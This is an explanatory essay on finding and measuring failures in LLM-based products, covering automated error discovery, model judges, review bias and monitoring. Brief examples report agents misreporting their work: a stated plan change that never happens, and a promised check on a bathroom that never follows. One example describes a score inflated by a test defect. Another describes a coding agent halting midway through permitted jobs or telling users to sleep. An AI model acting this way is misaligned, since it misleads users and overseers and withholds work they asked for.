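A model judge checks for failures that a person has already named, so its agreement with experts is weak evidence that a model could identify failures on its own. That ability would be valuable because the leasing agent reads 100 of the month's 10,000 conversations, while a model can read them all. Researchers have built systems that attempt to find failures, and on benchmark tasks these systems recover most of what experts found. Husain and Shankar object that a model will readily approve conversations that the product's owner would fail.

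### How AutoTraceGT builds its list

Lu and colleagues designed AutoTraceGT to carry out grounded theory with no person in the loop. Several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, divide up the work:

1. **Open coding.** One agent reads a single trace in chunks of 50 messages, carrying a short memo from chunk to chunk. For each behaviour worth noting it writes a label of two to five words, the steps where the behaviour occurred, and a brief quotation as evidence. On the Californian's trace it might write "reschedules by booking again" and cite the two tool calls.
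2. **Grouping.** A second agent sorts the labels from a batch of 30 traces into categories. Each category gets a definition and keeps links to the labels behind it.
3. **Codebook management.** A third agent compares the new categories with the running list, called the codebook. It merges each one into an existing category, adds it, splits a category or flags a problem, and logs its reason.
4. **Stopping.** The loop ends at saturation, when two batches in a row add few new categories.
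5. **Theory.** A last agent picks a core category and writes an account of how the others relate to it.

The log lets a person check the work afterwards. In runs by a software engineering agent, the category "edit application errors" started with 9 supporting labels and had 84 by the tenth version of the codebook, after the manager merged in ten similar proposals. Anyone who thinks "misapplied edits" should have been its own category can find in the log where it went and why.

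The manager is instructed to merge wherever it can, so it could stop adding categories even if the traces contained new kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated a run with instructions that favoured neither merging nor adding. The share of additions barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.9%, but the list ended with 26 categories instead of 20. The second run also didn't follow the stopping rule, which may explain some of the difference. When they replaced the GPT models with Gemini 3 Flash, the typical list had 11 categories. The number of failure modes on such a list depends partly on the prompt and the model, so a team shouldn't read much into it.

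### Comparing it with experts' lists

Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT on three benchmarks for which experts had listed failure types in earlier research. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a simulated home, GAIA of questions that need web research, and WebShop of purchases from a simulated shop. AutoTraceGT, running on GPT-5-mini, read 100 failed runs from ALFWorld and 50 from each of the others. GPT-5 then judged which of AutoTraceGT's categories matched the experts' failure types, and whether the categories covered the experts' explanation of each run. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini as many traces as it could hold at once and asked it to list the failure types in a single pass.

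| | Experts' failure modes covered | Same, single pass | Individual explanations covered | Same, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 46.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% | 78.8% |

Working in batches clearly works better than pasting everything into one prompt. The percentages in the first column are best taken as approximate, since the experts' ALFWorld list has 15 failure modes and 75% of 15 isn't a whole number. The individual explanations matter more to a product team. In 42% of the failed GAIA runs, AutoTraceGT had no category for what the experts thought had gone wrong.

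It also produced 17 categories that matched nothing on the experts' lists. Two graduate students reviewed them with excerpts from the traces. Both considered all 17 real behaviours, and they agreed that 14 were failures. One category, from GAIA, was an agent that announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. The experts had sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, such as planning or action, and this one falls between the two. Nurture Boss's assistant did much the same when it promised to check on a bathroom and never did, and Husain gave that failure its own category.

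Using a model to judge coverage is a weakness, but Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments fairly well. The same students labelled 100 pairs of categories as matching or not. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with GPT-5. In seven of the eight cases where the students agreed with each other but not with GPT-5, GPT-5 had wrongly rejected a match, so the true coverage may be slightly higher than the table shows.

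The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Every run in the comparison had failed, so AutoTraceGT didn't have to detect whether anything was wrong, which is often the hard part with a leasing conversation. The tasks also have definite goals. An agent in WebShop either buys the right item or doesn't, so the system doesn't have to guess what a landlord would want.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used AutoTraceGT's categories to predict, from the first half of a run, whether it would fail. They compared these predictions with ones based on categories that a model had written after seeing a few examples. In software engineering and web browsing, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted better in seven of eight comparisons. In customer service, the closest of the three to a leasing assistant, they predicted worse with all four models tested. Combining the two sets usually helped.

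With GPT-5-mini, AutoTraceGT produced a complete codebook for between $0.74 and $1.91. Lu and colleagues compare this with $3.33 for a person who spends eight minutes on one trace at $25 an hour. At Husain's pace of 30 seconds a trace, the same person would cost about 21 cents a trace, or $21 for a hundred, so automating the first hundred saves little money. Automating the rest saves much more, since open coding of 10,000 customer-service traces would cost roughly $47, against about $2,080 for a person at that pace. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories AutoTraceGT produces as hypotheses for people to review.

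### One list for every agent, or one for each

A team could skip discovery and borrow an existing list of failures. The best-known is MAST, which researchers made by hand in 2025 by applying grounded theory to more than 150 traces of multi-agent systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, in coordination between agents, and in checking the result. A team can use such a list to look for agents that ignore instructions or stop too early, but the list can't include failures specific to the team's product, such as "offers a kind of tour the building doesn't provide".

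*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MAST, introduces AdaMAST, a system that writes a new list of failure modes for each product. The lists share only three headings, for failures of the system as a whole, of a particular role within it, and of knowledge about the subject. Models study a sample of traces to learn the domain and the roles, propose failure modes under each heading, and remove duplicates. AdaMAST then runs a test that AutoTraceGT lacks, in which four models independently label five traces not used to write the list. It accepts the list only if the models' average kappa reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures they found. Otherwise it edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds.

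Cemri and colleagues say this test shows only that models can apply the list consistently. Four models could agree that offering a virtual tour was good service, and all be wrong.

Lists of failure modes for six domains had little in common. On average, two lists shared 14% of the failure modes that appeared on either. When the researchers grouped the failure modes into broad families, such as getting stuck in a loop, the overlap rose to 50%. General lists like MAST therefore seem to capture the broad families but miss more specific failure modes.

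Tailoring the list to the system helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. In one experiment, coding agents checked their work against a list before submitting it. Claude Code solved 64.0% of the tasks with no list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST's list, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks. SWE-agent solved 50% with no reflection, 60% when it reflected without a list, 68% with MAST and 70% with AdaMAST. The difference between its last two scores is one task out of 50. MAST, the hand-made list, produced half of the improvement for Claude Code and nearly all of it for SWE-agent. However, software agents fail in rather similar ways. A leasing assistant differs more from the systems that MAST describes, so it may benefit more from a list of its own.

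In the same study, Cemri and colleagues had a model mark every failure mode it saw in 85 runs of command-line tasks that an agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The median was four failure modes in failed runs and three in successful ones. A team that counted everything a model flagged would find many "failures" in conversations that ended well, and someone would still have to decide which of them mattered to a renter.

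In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025), five models from different companies read about 1,000 reports by research agents and proposed failure concepts, which the team reduced to 51. Three experts then labelled samples of 24 and later 54 records, spent about five hours after each round discussing their disagreements, and helped to settle on 14 categories. Labelling 36 more records from two other agents produced nothing new, and the team concluded that its list was saturated. By the rule of three, a failure that affects about 8% of such records could still be absent from a sample of 36. The models had also started from concepts taken partly from MAST, so it is hard to tell how much of the list they discovered.

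### Pinpointing the error

Naming a product's typical failures is easier than finding the exact step where one run went wrong. Benchmarks such as TRAIL measure the ability to find that step, using traces in which experts have marked the errors. Cemri and colleagues used 117 TRAIL traces of agents answering GAIA questions. Four software engineers had annotated these traces using 20 categories. When a panel of four models labelled the traces with the same categories, its agreement with the engineers reached a kappa of 0.52. Surprisingly, kappa rose to 0.68 when the panel used AdaMAST's categories, even though the engineers had used the other set. Both figures measure agreement on broad areas of failure, so they show that the models usually identified the right area but not whether they found the specific error.

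Scores for exact diagnosis are much lower. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, found that the best model they tried without special tools, GPT-5.1, attributed failures with only 18% accuracy. Their own system, AgentScope, turns a trace into a graph of reasoning steps and actions. It checks the graph for particular faults, such as an action that doesn't fit its stated purpose, and picks the fault that best explains the bad outcome. On Who&When, a benchmark for finding the decisive step, AgentScope's accuracy ranged from 25% to 78% on traces from automatically generated agent systems and from 22% to 34% on traces from systems designed by people. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models may well do better.

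Part of the difficulty is deciding which error counts. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, but Bi and colleagues point out that a capable agent may later correct it. They built another dataset by taking successful runs and inserting a failure that ruins the outcome. AgentScope scored between 28% and 54% on it. The same objection applies to Husain's rule of noting the first error and moving on. If the assistant looked up the wrong week, noticed, and booked the right one, the first error didn't harm the customer.

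A product team needs to know which conversations went wrong and roughly how, but it may not need the exact step where each one failed. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) reports experiments on automating this kind of analysis. Atla sells evaluation tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results, though several of them reflect poorly on automation.

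Atla's annotators went through about 50 failed customer-service traces step by step. They agreed closely on where the errors were (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87), but hardly at all when choosing each error's type from a fixed list (0.09). When they wrote free notes that Atla later sorted into types, agreement was 0.76. This is some of the best evidence for writing notes before choosing categories, at least if the ready-made list fits the product badly.

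Atla then had a model write the notes. People agreed with 88.5% of the error locations it flagged but with only 64.3% of its explanations, and neither figure includes errors the model missed. In a separate test, a model that read each trace all at once caught 55% of the failed tasks, and 72% when it also had step-by-step notes. Atla gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so these results don't show how well the model distinguishes failures from successes, since it could have caught every failure by calling every trace a failure.

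Grouping also went badly when a model received all the notes in one prompt, because it produced vague patterns such as "inappropriate handoffs". Atla got better results by having software cluster notes with similar meanings and then asking a model to name each cluster. A model judge rated 87.5% of those patterns as specific, compared with 54.7% from the single prompt. Hamel's Blog's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) describes how a team may never notice that its product is slow if a model files users' repeated complaints of "lag" under a vague heading like "performance issues".

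### Would ChatGPT approve the virtual tour?

The case against automated discovery rests mainly on examples. On Lenny's Podcast, Shankar discussed the Californian whose virtual tour was at a building that offers only in-person visits. She said she could guarantee ChatGPT would find no error in the conversation, whereas Husain knew the product had no virtual tours.

The pair tested that prediction in *How to Master AI Evals*. They said ChatGPT often approves flawed traces in their classes, then gave it the trace of the renter who didn't want a bathroom connected to the bedroom. This time ChatGPT noticed that the assistant hadn't dealt with her request. It also objected that the assistant had picked out only three flats, which the pair thought was about right for a text message. They added that ChatGPT wouldn't know that formatting codes show up as stray symbols on a phone. This one live test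 of a 2025 model partly contradicted their prediction, but the last two points still gave them reasons to want a person to review traces.

The first three failures in the table come from missing context (facts the company already has), and the other two involve preferences.

| What the assistant did | What a model would need in order to judge it |
|---|---|
| Offered a virtual tour | The building gives tours in person only |
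| "Moved" a tour by booking a second one | The booking tool doesn't cancel the earlier appointment |
| Sent formatting codes by text | Phones show them as asterisks and brackets |
| Listed three flats out of many | How many the landlord wants renters to see |
| Let a renter go when no flat had a study | How hard the landlord wants it to pursue a possible tenant |

A team can supply the missing context by giving the model the landlord's website, the tool's documentation and a note on how messages reach the customer. A capable model would then probably catch the virtual tour. Some of the evidence is already in the trace, which includes the second booking and the renter pointing out that the assistant had given the wrong date. Shankar's example is therefore a good argument against pasting a bare conversation into ChatGPT, but a weak one against using a model with access to the company's documents.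 A team could easily test this by running the same trace with and without the line about tours, but the podcast doesn't report such a test.

Preferences are harder to give a model, because they may not be written down anywhere. The landlord may never have considered how many flats to list in a text, and may form a view only after seeing one with three, or with thirty. EvalGen's users had the same difficulty with hashtags. Once the landlord has decided, a model can be given the preference like any other fact and apply it to every trace. Until then, the model can only guess at what landlords generally want. Its guesses may be quite good, since most people in the business would agree that the renter who wanted a study deserved a better answer.

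Sometimes people's corrections already record their preferences. In *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* (Yang, 2026), Husain and Shankar audit the tests that podcast host Peter Yang had built for an AI tool that helps produce his show. Many of the tests checked rules Yang had set in advance, such as a length limit for each takeaway, but almost none were based on actual failures. Husain and Shankar advise running the tool on at least a dozen past interviews and comparing its drafts with Yang's final edits. A leasing company whose staff correct the assistant's emails before sending them could do the same, and a model could do much of the comparing.

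Hamel's Blog goes further and says people should also do the search for root causes. It argues that only human review will catch bugs confined to particular situations, such as when users paste data from Excel. But models seem better suited to finding these bugs. A person who reads a hundred traces may see one pasted spreadsheet, while a model that reads ten thousand will see a hundred and can compare them with the rest.

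### Error Discovery

Husain and Shankar no longer defend purely manual reading of traces. Their free instructions for coding agents now include a set called Error Discovery. Their page on the evals skills recommends it to teams that have traces but haven't analysed them. According to ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026), the agent first studies the data, then builds a review page to suit it and selects a varied sample of traces. The instructions limit the skill to interactive sessions, so a team can't leave it to run unattended.

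As the person then reads traces and writes notes, the agent revises the list of failure modes and checks the earlier traces for each new pattern (Husain, 2026, *Automating Error Analysis*). This spares her from rereading those traces whenever she adds a rule, one of the most tedious parts of the manual method.

The agent also chooses what she reads next. This is active learning, in which software picks the examples whose labels it is likely to learn most from. The agent can divide her time between traces like the last failure, which help define that failure, and traces unlike any she has read, which may reveal a new one. Because the agent selects them, the traces she reads are no longer a random sample.

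Once she has read about 30 traces unaided, as Husain and Shankar advise, she can accept or reject similar cases that the agent proposes. Her rejections measure how often the agent's proposals are wrong, but not how many failures it misses. Suppose the agent searches 10,000 conversations and proposes 400 in which the assistant ignored the pet policy. She checks 50 of them at random and accepts 40, which suggests about 320 real failures. She then reads 100 random conversations from the other 9,600 and finds two more failures, which suggests the agent missed about 192. It therefore found roughly 320 out of 512, or 62%.

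The estimate rests on only two cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the agent's share is wide, from about 32% to 93%. But without the 100 extra conversations she would have no estimate, and an agent that was right four times out of five would have seemed thoroughly dependable.

### Whether suggestions steer the reviewer

Reading the first 30 traces unaided guards against anchoring, the tendency of an early suggestion to influence later judgments. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Reviewers have more reason to rely on a model's suggestion than on a number from a wheel, because the suggestion is relevant to the question.

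In trace review, a missed failure is probably more dangerous than a false suggestion, which the reviewer can check against the trace and reject. If the agent marks the wrong date in a conversation but misses the failure involving the dog, she may confirm the date error and move on. Her verdict will look like independent agreement with the agent, and no one will count the pet failure.

Husain's trial of Anthropic's eval builder shows how a tool can steer people even earlier. Before Husain and a colleague had read any conversations, the tool marked one possible failure, involving the rules for transferring calls, as the recommended choice for a test. They accepted it because they expected typical users would. Later the tool displayed total counts of its labels, along with a question about whether they would have scored any case differently. The trial illustrates the risk but does not measure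 it, because the two were deliberately acting as compliant users.

Some measurements suggest that a list of failure modes can bias a model. Cemri and colleagues gave models the list and asked them to predict whether a run had succeeded. When the models had to check the run against every item before answering, their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points, because they predicted failure even for runs that had succeeded. The experiment tested only models, but a human reviewer who works through a list of twenty possible faults could easily become too severe in the same way. Existing lists can also make it harder to develop new ones. Atla says its staff spent several weeks trying to fit new kinds of error into categories from an earlier benchmark.

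A product team can measure how the model's suggestions affect its own reviewers by splitting, say, 60 traces in half. The leasing agent reads the first half with the suggestions showing and the second half without them, while a colleague does the reverse. The team then compares how many failures each of them finds, with and without suggestions, that the model had *not* suggested. If the two find eleven of these without suggestions and four with them, the suggestions are probably narrowing what they notice. The team could also plant ten false suggestions and count how many the reviewers accept.

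Thirty traces take about 15 minutes to read, so it makes sense to read the first ones without the agent's suggestions, even if the bias turns out to be small. But this only prevents bias in finding common failures, because the reviewer will see most rare ones for the first time after the suggestions begin, unless the agent also hides its suggestions for some later traces.

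## Combining review, automated checks and live product data

Reading traces, running checks before each release and watching live traffic all take time away from building the product, and most teams manage only some of this work.

### What teams do

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Seventeen were collecting user feedback, 15 were working with domain experts and 13 were running some kind of automated test. Twelve described informal "vibe checks". Only three used model judges, and another had rejected them as a "black box".

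Some of the vibe checks were fairly orderly. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, scored each reply out of ten on whether it sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded the scores in a huge spreadsheet. She still described the result as "based on vibes". Eleven people were trying to turn such habits into something their team could reuse, but most of them said they hadn't yet succeeded.

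Large companies automate more. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then surveyed its developers. About half of the respondents (50.6%) had tried using models as judges, and nearly all of those found them at least somewhat useful. But 65.6% agreed that evaluations run by models are unreliable and often need several attempts. The researchers also found teams using a model to check the syntax of generated code, a task ordinary software does better. Only 29.6% had automated evaluations running on a schedule.

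In the survey's best-known result, 76.6% of respondents reported spending manual effort on evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues restate this as teams spending 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, which is a much stronger claim. They also write that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms, but in the survey 36.3% is the share who reported lacking them. Neither error affects their own interviews.

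Of the 12,878 people Nahar and colleagues emailed, 182 answered the questions about LLMs, so the percentages are a rough guide to practice at Microsoft and a less reliable one to other companies. They are also two years old. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, points out that interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents. Most of van der Maden and colleagues' participants worked on question answering, dialogue or summaries, and a team whose assistant books tours has more to check than they did.

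### When a score leads nowhere

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. A low score can come from the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model, its settings or some combination. One designer asked what a team should do with "a 4.6 out of ten" if it doesn't know the cause. User comments can be just as hard to act on. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this themselves. They believed her, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions.

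A researcher at a software company asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the customer's documents support its answers. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score. The team had chosen groundedness because people objected to it least. Better diagnostic tools wouldn't have helped much here, because nobody had agreed to act on the score.

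Specific failure modes make diagnosis easier. Suppose the leasing team knows that the assistant ignored the pet policy in 12 of 100 conversations. An engineer can open those 12 traces and check whether the policy was among the retrieved documents. If it was ninth in the list, she can move it to the top and run the request again. If the assistant still ignores it, she can try a clearer instruction and then a stronger model.

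Van der Maden and colleagues propose that teams plan their evaluation while they design the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice the failure, and what it could change in response. One participant did this with a method from safety engineering, system-theoretic process analysis. His team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement so that it could trace a failed test to a specific requirement.

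They also recommend keeping a shared log of observations, holding a weekly half-hour meeting to update the criteria, and asking experts why an output is wrong, not only whether it is. Teams should make one change at a time and record the date, the effect and whether they kept the change.

These habits are sensible, but the evidence for them is weak. They come from what participants said had worked and from related research, and nobody compared teams that adopted them with teams that didn't. Changing one thing at a time can also mislead a team. An instruction to quote the pet policy has no effect if the retrieval step doesn't supply the policy, so a team that tested the instruction alone would probably discard it, even though the product needs both the instruction and a fix to retrieval.

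The researchers conclude more broadly that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to LLMs, not a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Their interviews show that practitioners depend on it and value it. But the researchers recorded what people said they did, without testing the products, so they can't tell how many faults informal judgement misses.

### From a fault to a test, and sometimes back out

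Once a team has its list of failures, it fixes the obvious ones and builds evaluators for those that persist. In the hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar add that if a team has only imagined a serious error, someone should provoke it at least once before anyone writes a test for it.

The tests that run before a release cover the product's main tasks and its past failures. Husain and Shankar say these test sets often grow to 100 examples or more, and they prefer code checks because the team runs them often. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Early changes to a product tend to have large effects, so a small set is enough to reveal them.

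Because answers vary, one run of each test may not be enough. If the assistant books the right date 90% of the time, a single run will usually pass, but three runs will all pass only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Anthropic recommends measuring how often all runs pass for products whose customers expect them to work every time.

After release, the team runs its judges on a sample of live conversations. Husain and Shankar advise putting a confidence interval around each live metric and investigating if the lower bound falls below a threshold. Suppose the team wants at least 92% of conversations handled correctly, and 376 of a sample of 400 are. That is 94%, but the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 96%, so the team should investigate. With the same percentage in a sample of 1,600, the lower bound would be nearly 93%, which would not trigger an investigation. The interval needs the usual correction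 for the judge's mistakes. When someone reading the failures finds a new kind, the team adds an example to the tests it runs before the next release.

A few checks, called guardrails, can run before the customer sees the reply and block it. They need to be fast and almost never wrong. Stripping formatting codes from text messages is a good use of a guardrail. A model judge is usually too slow and makes too many mistakes to serve as one.

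Judges need fresh labels from time to time because customers and products change. Husain and Shankar expect weekly maintenance, while Anthropic thinks occasional human review is enough once a judge has proved reliable. Neither says how many labels to collect. A leasing agent could read 25 conversations that the handoff judge recently flagged and 25 that it passed. She would soon notice a rise in false alarms, but missed failures are harder to detect. Even if she finds no failures among the 25 passes, about one in nine of all the conversations the judge passes could contain one.

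Some developers at Microsoft weren't allowed to read their users' conversations. One team there showed users the judge's rating and asked whether they agreed, which gave the team labels without anyone reading the conversations.

Advice differs on tests that always pass. Husain and Shankar think such a test has stopped being useful, and would make it harder, run it less often or retire it, starting with expensive judges. Anthropic wants tests of existing abilities to pass nearly 100% of the time, because a drop then shows that something has broken. It keeps harder tasks in a separate set and moves them into the first set once the agent has mastered them. The disagreement is mostly about cost. Both would keep a code check that confirms a booking and costs almost nothing to run. Husain and Shankar would also keep an expensive judge that always passes if it guards against something like leaking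 a client's secrets.

Tests that have become too easy can also hide progress. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until Qodo built tests with longer and more complex tasks.

The intervals below come from the hamel.dev guide.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every change to code or prompts | Run the code checks |
| Every night | Run a cheap judge that still finds failures |
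| Every week | Read 10–20 traces, mainly unusual ones |
| Every 2–4 weeks | Read at least 100 fresh traces |
| Before a release | Run costly judges for the most serious failures |
| After an incident, a rise in complaints or a change of model | Repeat the error analysis |

Consultants' rule of thumb is that a new product needs a full analysis every week until its failures settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need it only monthly. I know of no study comparing different intervals, but a team can estimate roughly how many conversations a fault would affect between analyses. If a prompt change introduces a fault in 3% of 10,000 monthly conversations, it will affect about 70 in a week and 300 in a month. Reading 15 random traces gives only a 37% chance of seeing the fault, so the weekly reading depends heavily on picking suspicious traces.

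### Hours per month

The table estimates how much time the expert would spend reviewing the leasing assistant. Husain's pace of 30 seconds a trace is the fastest. Elsewhere in the hamel.dev guide, he and Shankar suggest reviewing 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour, which is up to 90 seconds each. Three minutes a trace allows for long conversations and careful notes. The number of releases and the number of labels for each judge are assumptions.

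| Monthly work | Traces | Hours at 30 seconds | Hours at 90 seconds | Hours at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full review | 100 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Light reading in the other three weeks | 45 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Reviews after two major changes | 70 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Fresh labels for two judges | 100 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Four half-hour meetings | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **315** | **4.6** | **9.9** | **17.8** |

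So the expert needs between half a day and a little over two days a month. Each new judge requires at least 135 more labels, which take between one and seven hours. According to the blurb for Husain and Shankar's episode of Lenny's Podcast, upkeep takes 30 minutes a week. That would cover about 80 traces a month at 90 seconds each, with no time left for other work, which might be enough for a stable product with no judges.

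For a tool that reviews contracts, at ten minutes a trace, the same schedule would take about 55 hours. That is a third of a lawyer's working month, and few firms would pay for it. Such a team could use the full review to supply some of the judges' labels, and have the lawyer review only the traces that a paralegal finds doubtful.

Evaluation also takes engineers' time. Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. That figure includes much ordinary debugging, and clients presumably hire them because they need help with evaluation, so it is a poor basis for other teams' planning.

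### What live users can show

Of the Microsoft respondents, 36.7% had used A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, and none of those respondents called them useless. The tests came late in the process. One engineer said that a change of model meant rerunning the offline tests, having people attack the product to expose harmful behaviour, and then getting approval from a safety board before running an A/B test.

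The difficulty for a smaller company is traffic. Suppose 10% of the leasing assistant's conversations lead to a tour that the renter attends, and the team hopes a new version will raise this to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

conversations in each group. At 10,000 a month, the test would run for about three months. A rise to 12% would need only 3,800 in each group, which takes a little over three weeks. A team that changes its prompt every few days can't test each change like this, and the test would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one renter in a thousand. Nor does it explain a result. If attendance falls, somebody has to read the conversations to find out why.

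All the Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed also used canary releases, in which a small group gets a new version before everyone else. These releases need far less traffic than a test designed to measure a small improvement, because their purpose is to catch serious faults early.

Feedback buttons produce weaker evidence. The Microsoft teams reported very low response rates for thumbs up and thumbs down, and a participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study who worked on legal research said that you can't tell from such a rating which of several possible errors occurred. User behaviour can be more informative. Microsoft tracks whether people notice a feature, try it and keep what it produced. Some teams also count how often the model apologises. A leasing company could count renters who book a second tour within an hour of booking the first, because the second booking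 may mean that the assistant got the date wrong.

Watching people use the product can correct the developers' idea of what counts as a failure. During tests of a car's voice assistant, the system did something only roughly related to a person's request. The engineers saw a bug, but the person was delighted and said it had done exactly what they wanted.

### The argument over Claude Code

People who think formal evaluation is overrated often cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a successful product that its developers built by using it. The developers' accounts of the early days partly support this. In *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny recalls giving his team the prototype about two days after he made it. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from soon after the 2025 launch, he says use spread to Anthropic's engineers and researchers until the chart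 of daily users was "vertical, like, for days". Cat Wu, the product manager, said most features came from people building what they wished the product had.

None of this shows that the team ran no tests, but Anthropic's guide confirms that Claude Code began with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users, and that evals came later. The team started with narrow evals for concision and file edits, then added others for behaviors such as over-engineering.

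By July 2026, the Claude Code team was making heavy use of both usage data and evals. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu said that new features go to Anthropic's staff first and are released to the public only after reaching set targets for active users and retention. The team also runs a suite of external evals and a larger internal suite, and uses them to check that a new model is better than the old one before switching. Users had complained that Claude Code told them it was time to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should continue. The team ranks such complaints and builds an eval for each in turn. Wu told Willison that these checks don't give the team complete confidence in a change to the system prompt.

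So Claude Code is evidence that a team can start without formal evals, but not that it can do without them altogether. Its developers also had advantages that most teams lack. They write code all day, so they are both the users and the domain experts. If 20 engineers each make 25 requests a day, they see 10,000 results in 20 working days, and they would encounter a failure with a 1% rate about 100 times. A reviewer with a sample of 100 traces would expect to see it about once. Many of the errors are also easy to spot, because the code doesn't run, and easy to undo.

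A leasing company's developers can test its assistant by posing as renters, but they know what it expects and will tend to type clear, complete requests. They also won't be the ones who arrive to find the leasing office closed when the assistant books the wrong week. Retention isn't much help either, since the landlord decides whether to keep the product and may never hear from the renters the product lost.

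Some evidence suggests that informal testing depends heavily on who does it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. They found that 82% had tested models informally with their own tasks, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had model judges compare two models' answers from each user's point of view. When the judges took a beginner's view, one model won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems and 77% on problems rewritten for the beginner. Neutral rewording barely changed the result. No real beginners took part, so the size of the shift means little, but the result fits the story of the patronising chatbot, which had seemed fine to the people who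 built it.

Informal testing is probably enough for a young product whose developers are typical users, use it heavily and would notice its mistakes at once. It stops being enough when customers differ from the developers, or when mistakes are serious or stay hidden. It also stops being enough as a product grows, even one like Claude Code, because nobody can check hundreds of past complaints from memory each time someone edits the prompt or a new model arrives. Anthropic says that when a new model comes out, teams without evals face weeks of testing, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic benefits when customers adopt its new models quickly, but the claim is plausible.

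### Reading the transcripts behind a good score

People tend to read traces when a score is bad, but Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case where reading them helped explain a good score. Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, found that a newer model did substantially better on a test involving database queries. He was about to report the gain to the company's researchers when he read the transcripts and saw that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

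Anthropic's rule is not to trust a score until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. Its guide recommends sorting user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week, much as Husain and Shankar do. It recommends larger studies with several trained raters only for calibrating judges and assessing subjective outputs.

Companies that build on Anthropic's models describe similar combinations. According to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), the video-editing company Descript replays real users' projects whenever it changes models, gets results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours, and uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide its work. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) describes a similar loop at Replit, whose agent builds apps, and claims that most teams can't build evals that predict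 how a model will perform in production. Both pages are short notices for conference talks, and neither gives data to support that claim. In the Microsoft survey, though, about half of respondents reported a significant gap between their offline and online metrics.

Anthropic compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, because one method can catch failures that another misses. If three methods each independently miss 30% of failures, only 2.7% get past all three. But methods that check the same messages tend to miss the same failures, so a code check on the calendar would catch more of the remaining failures than a second judge reading those messages.
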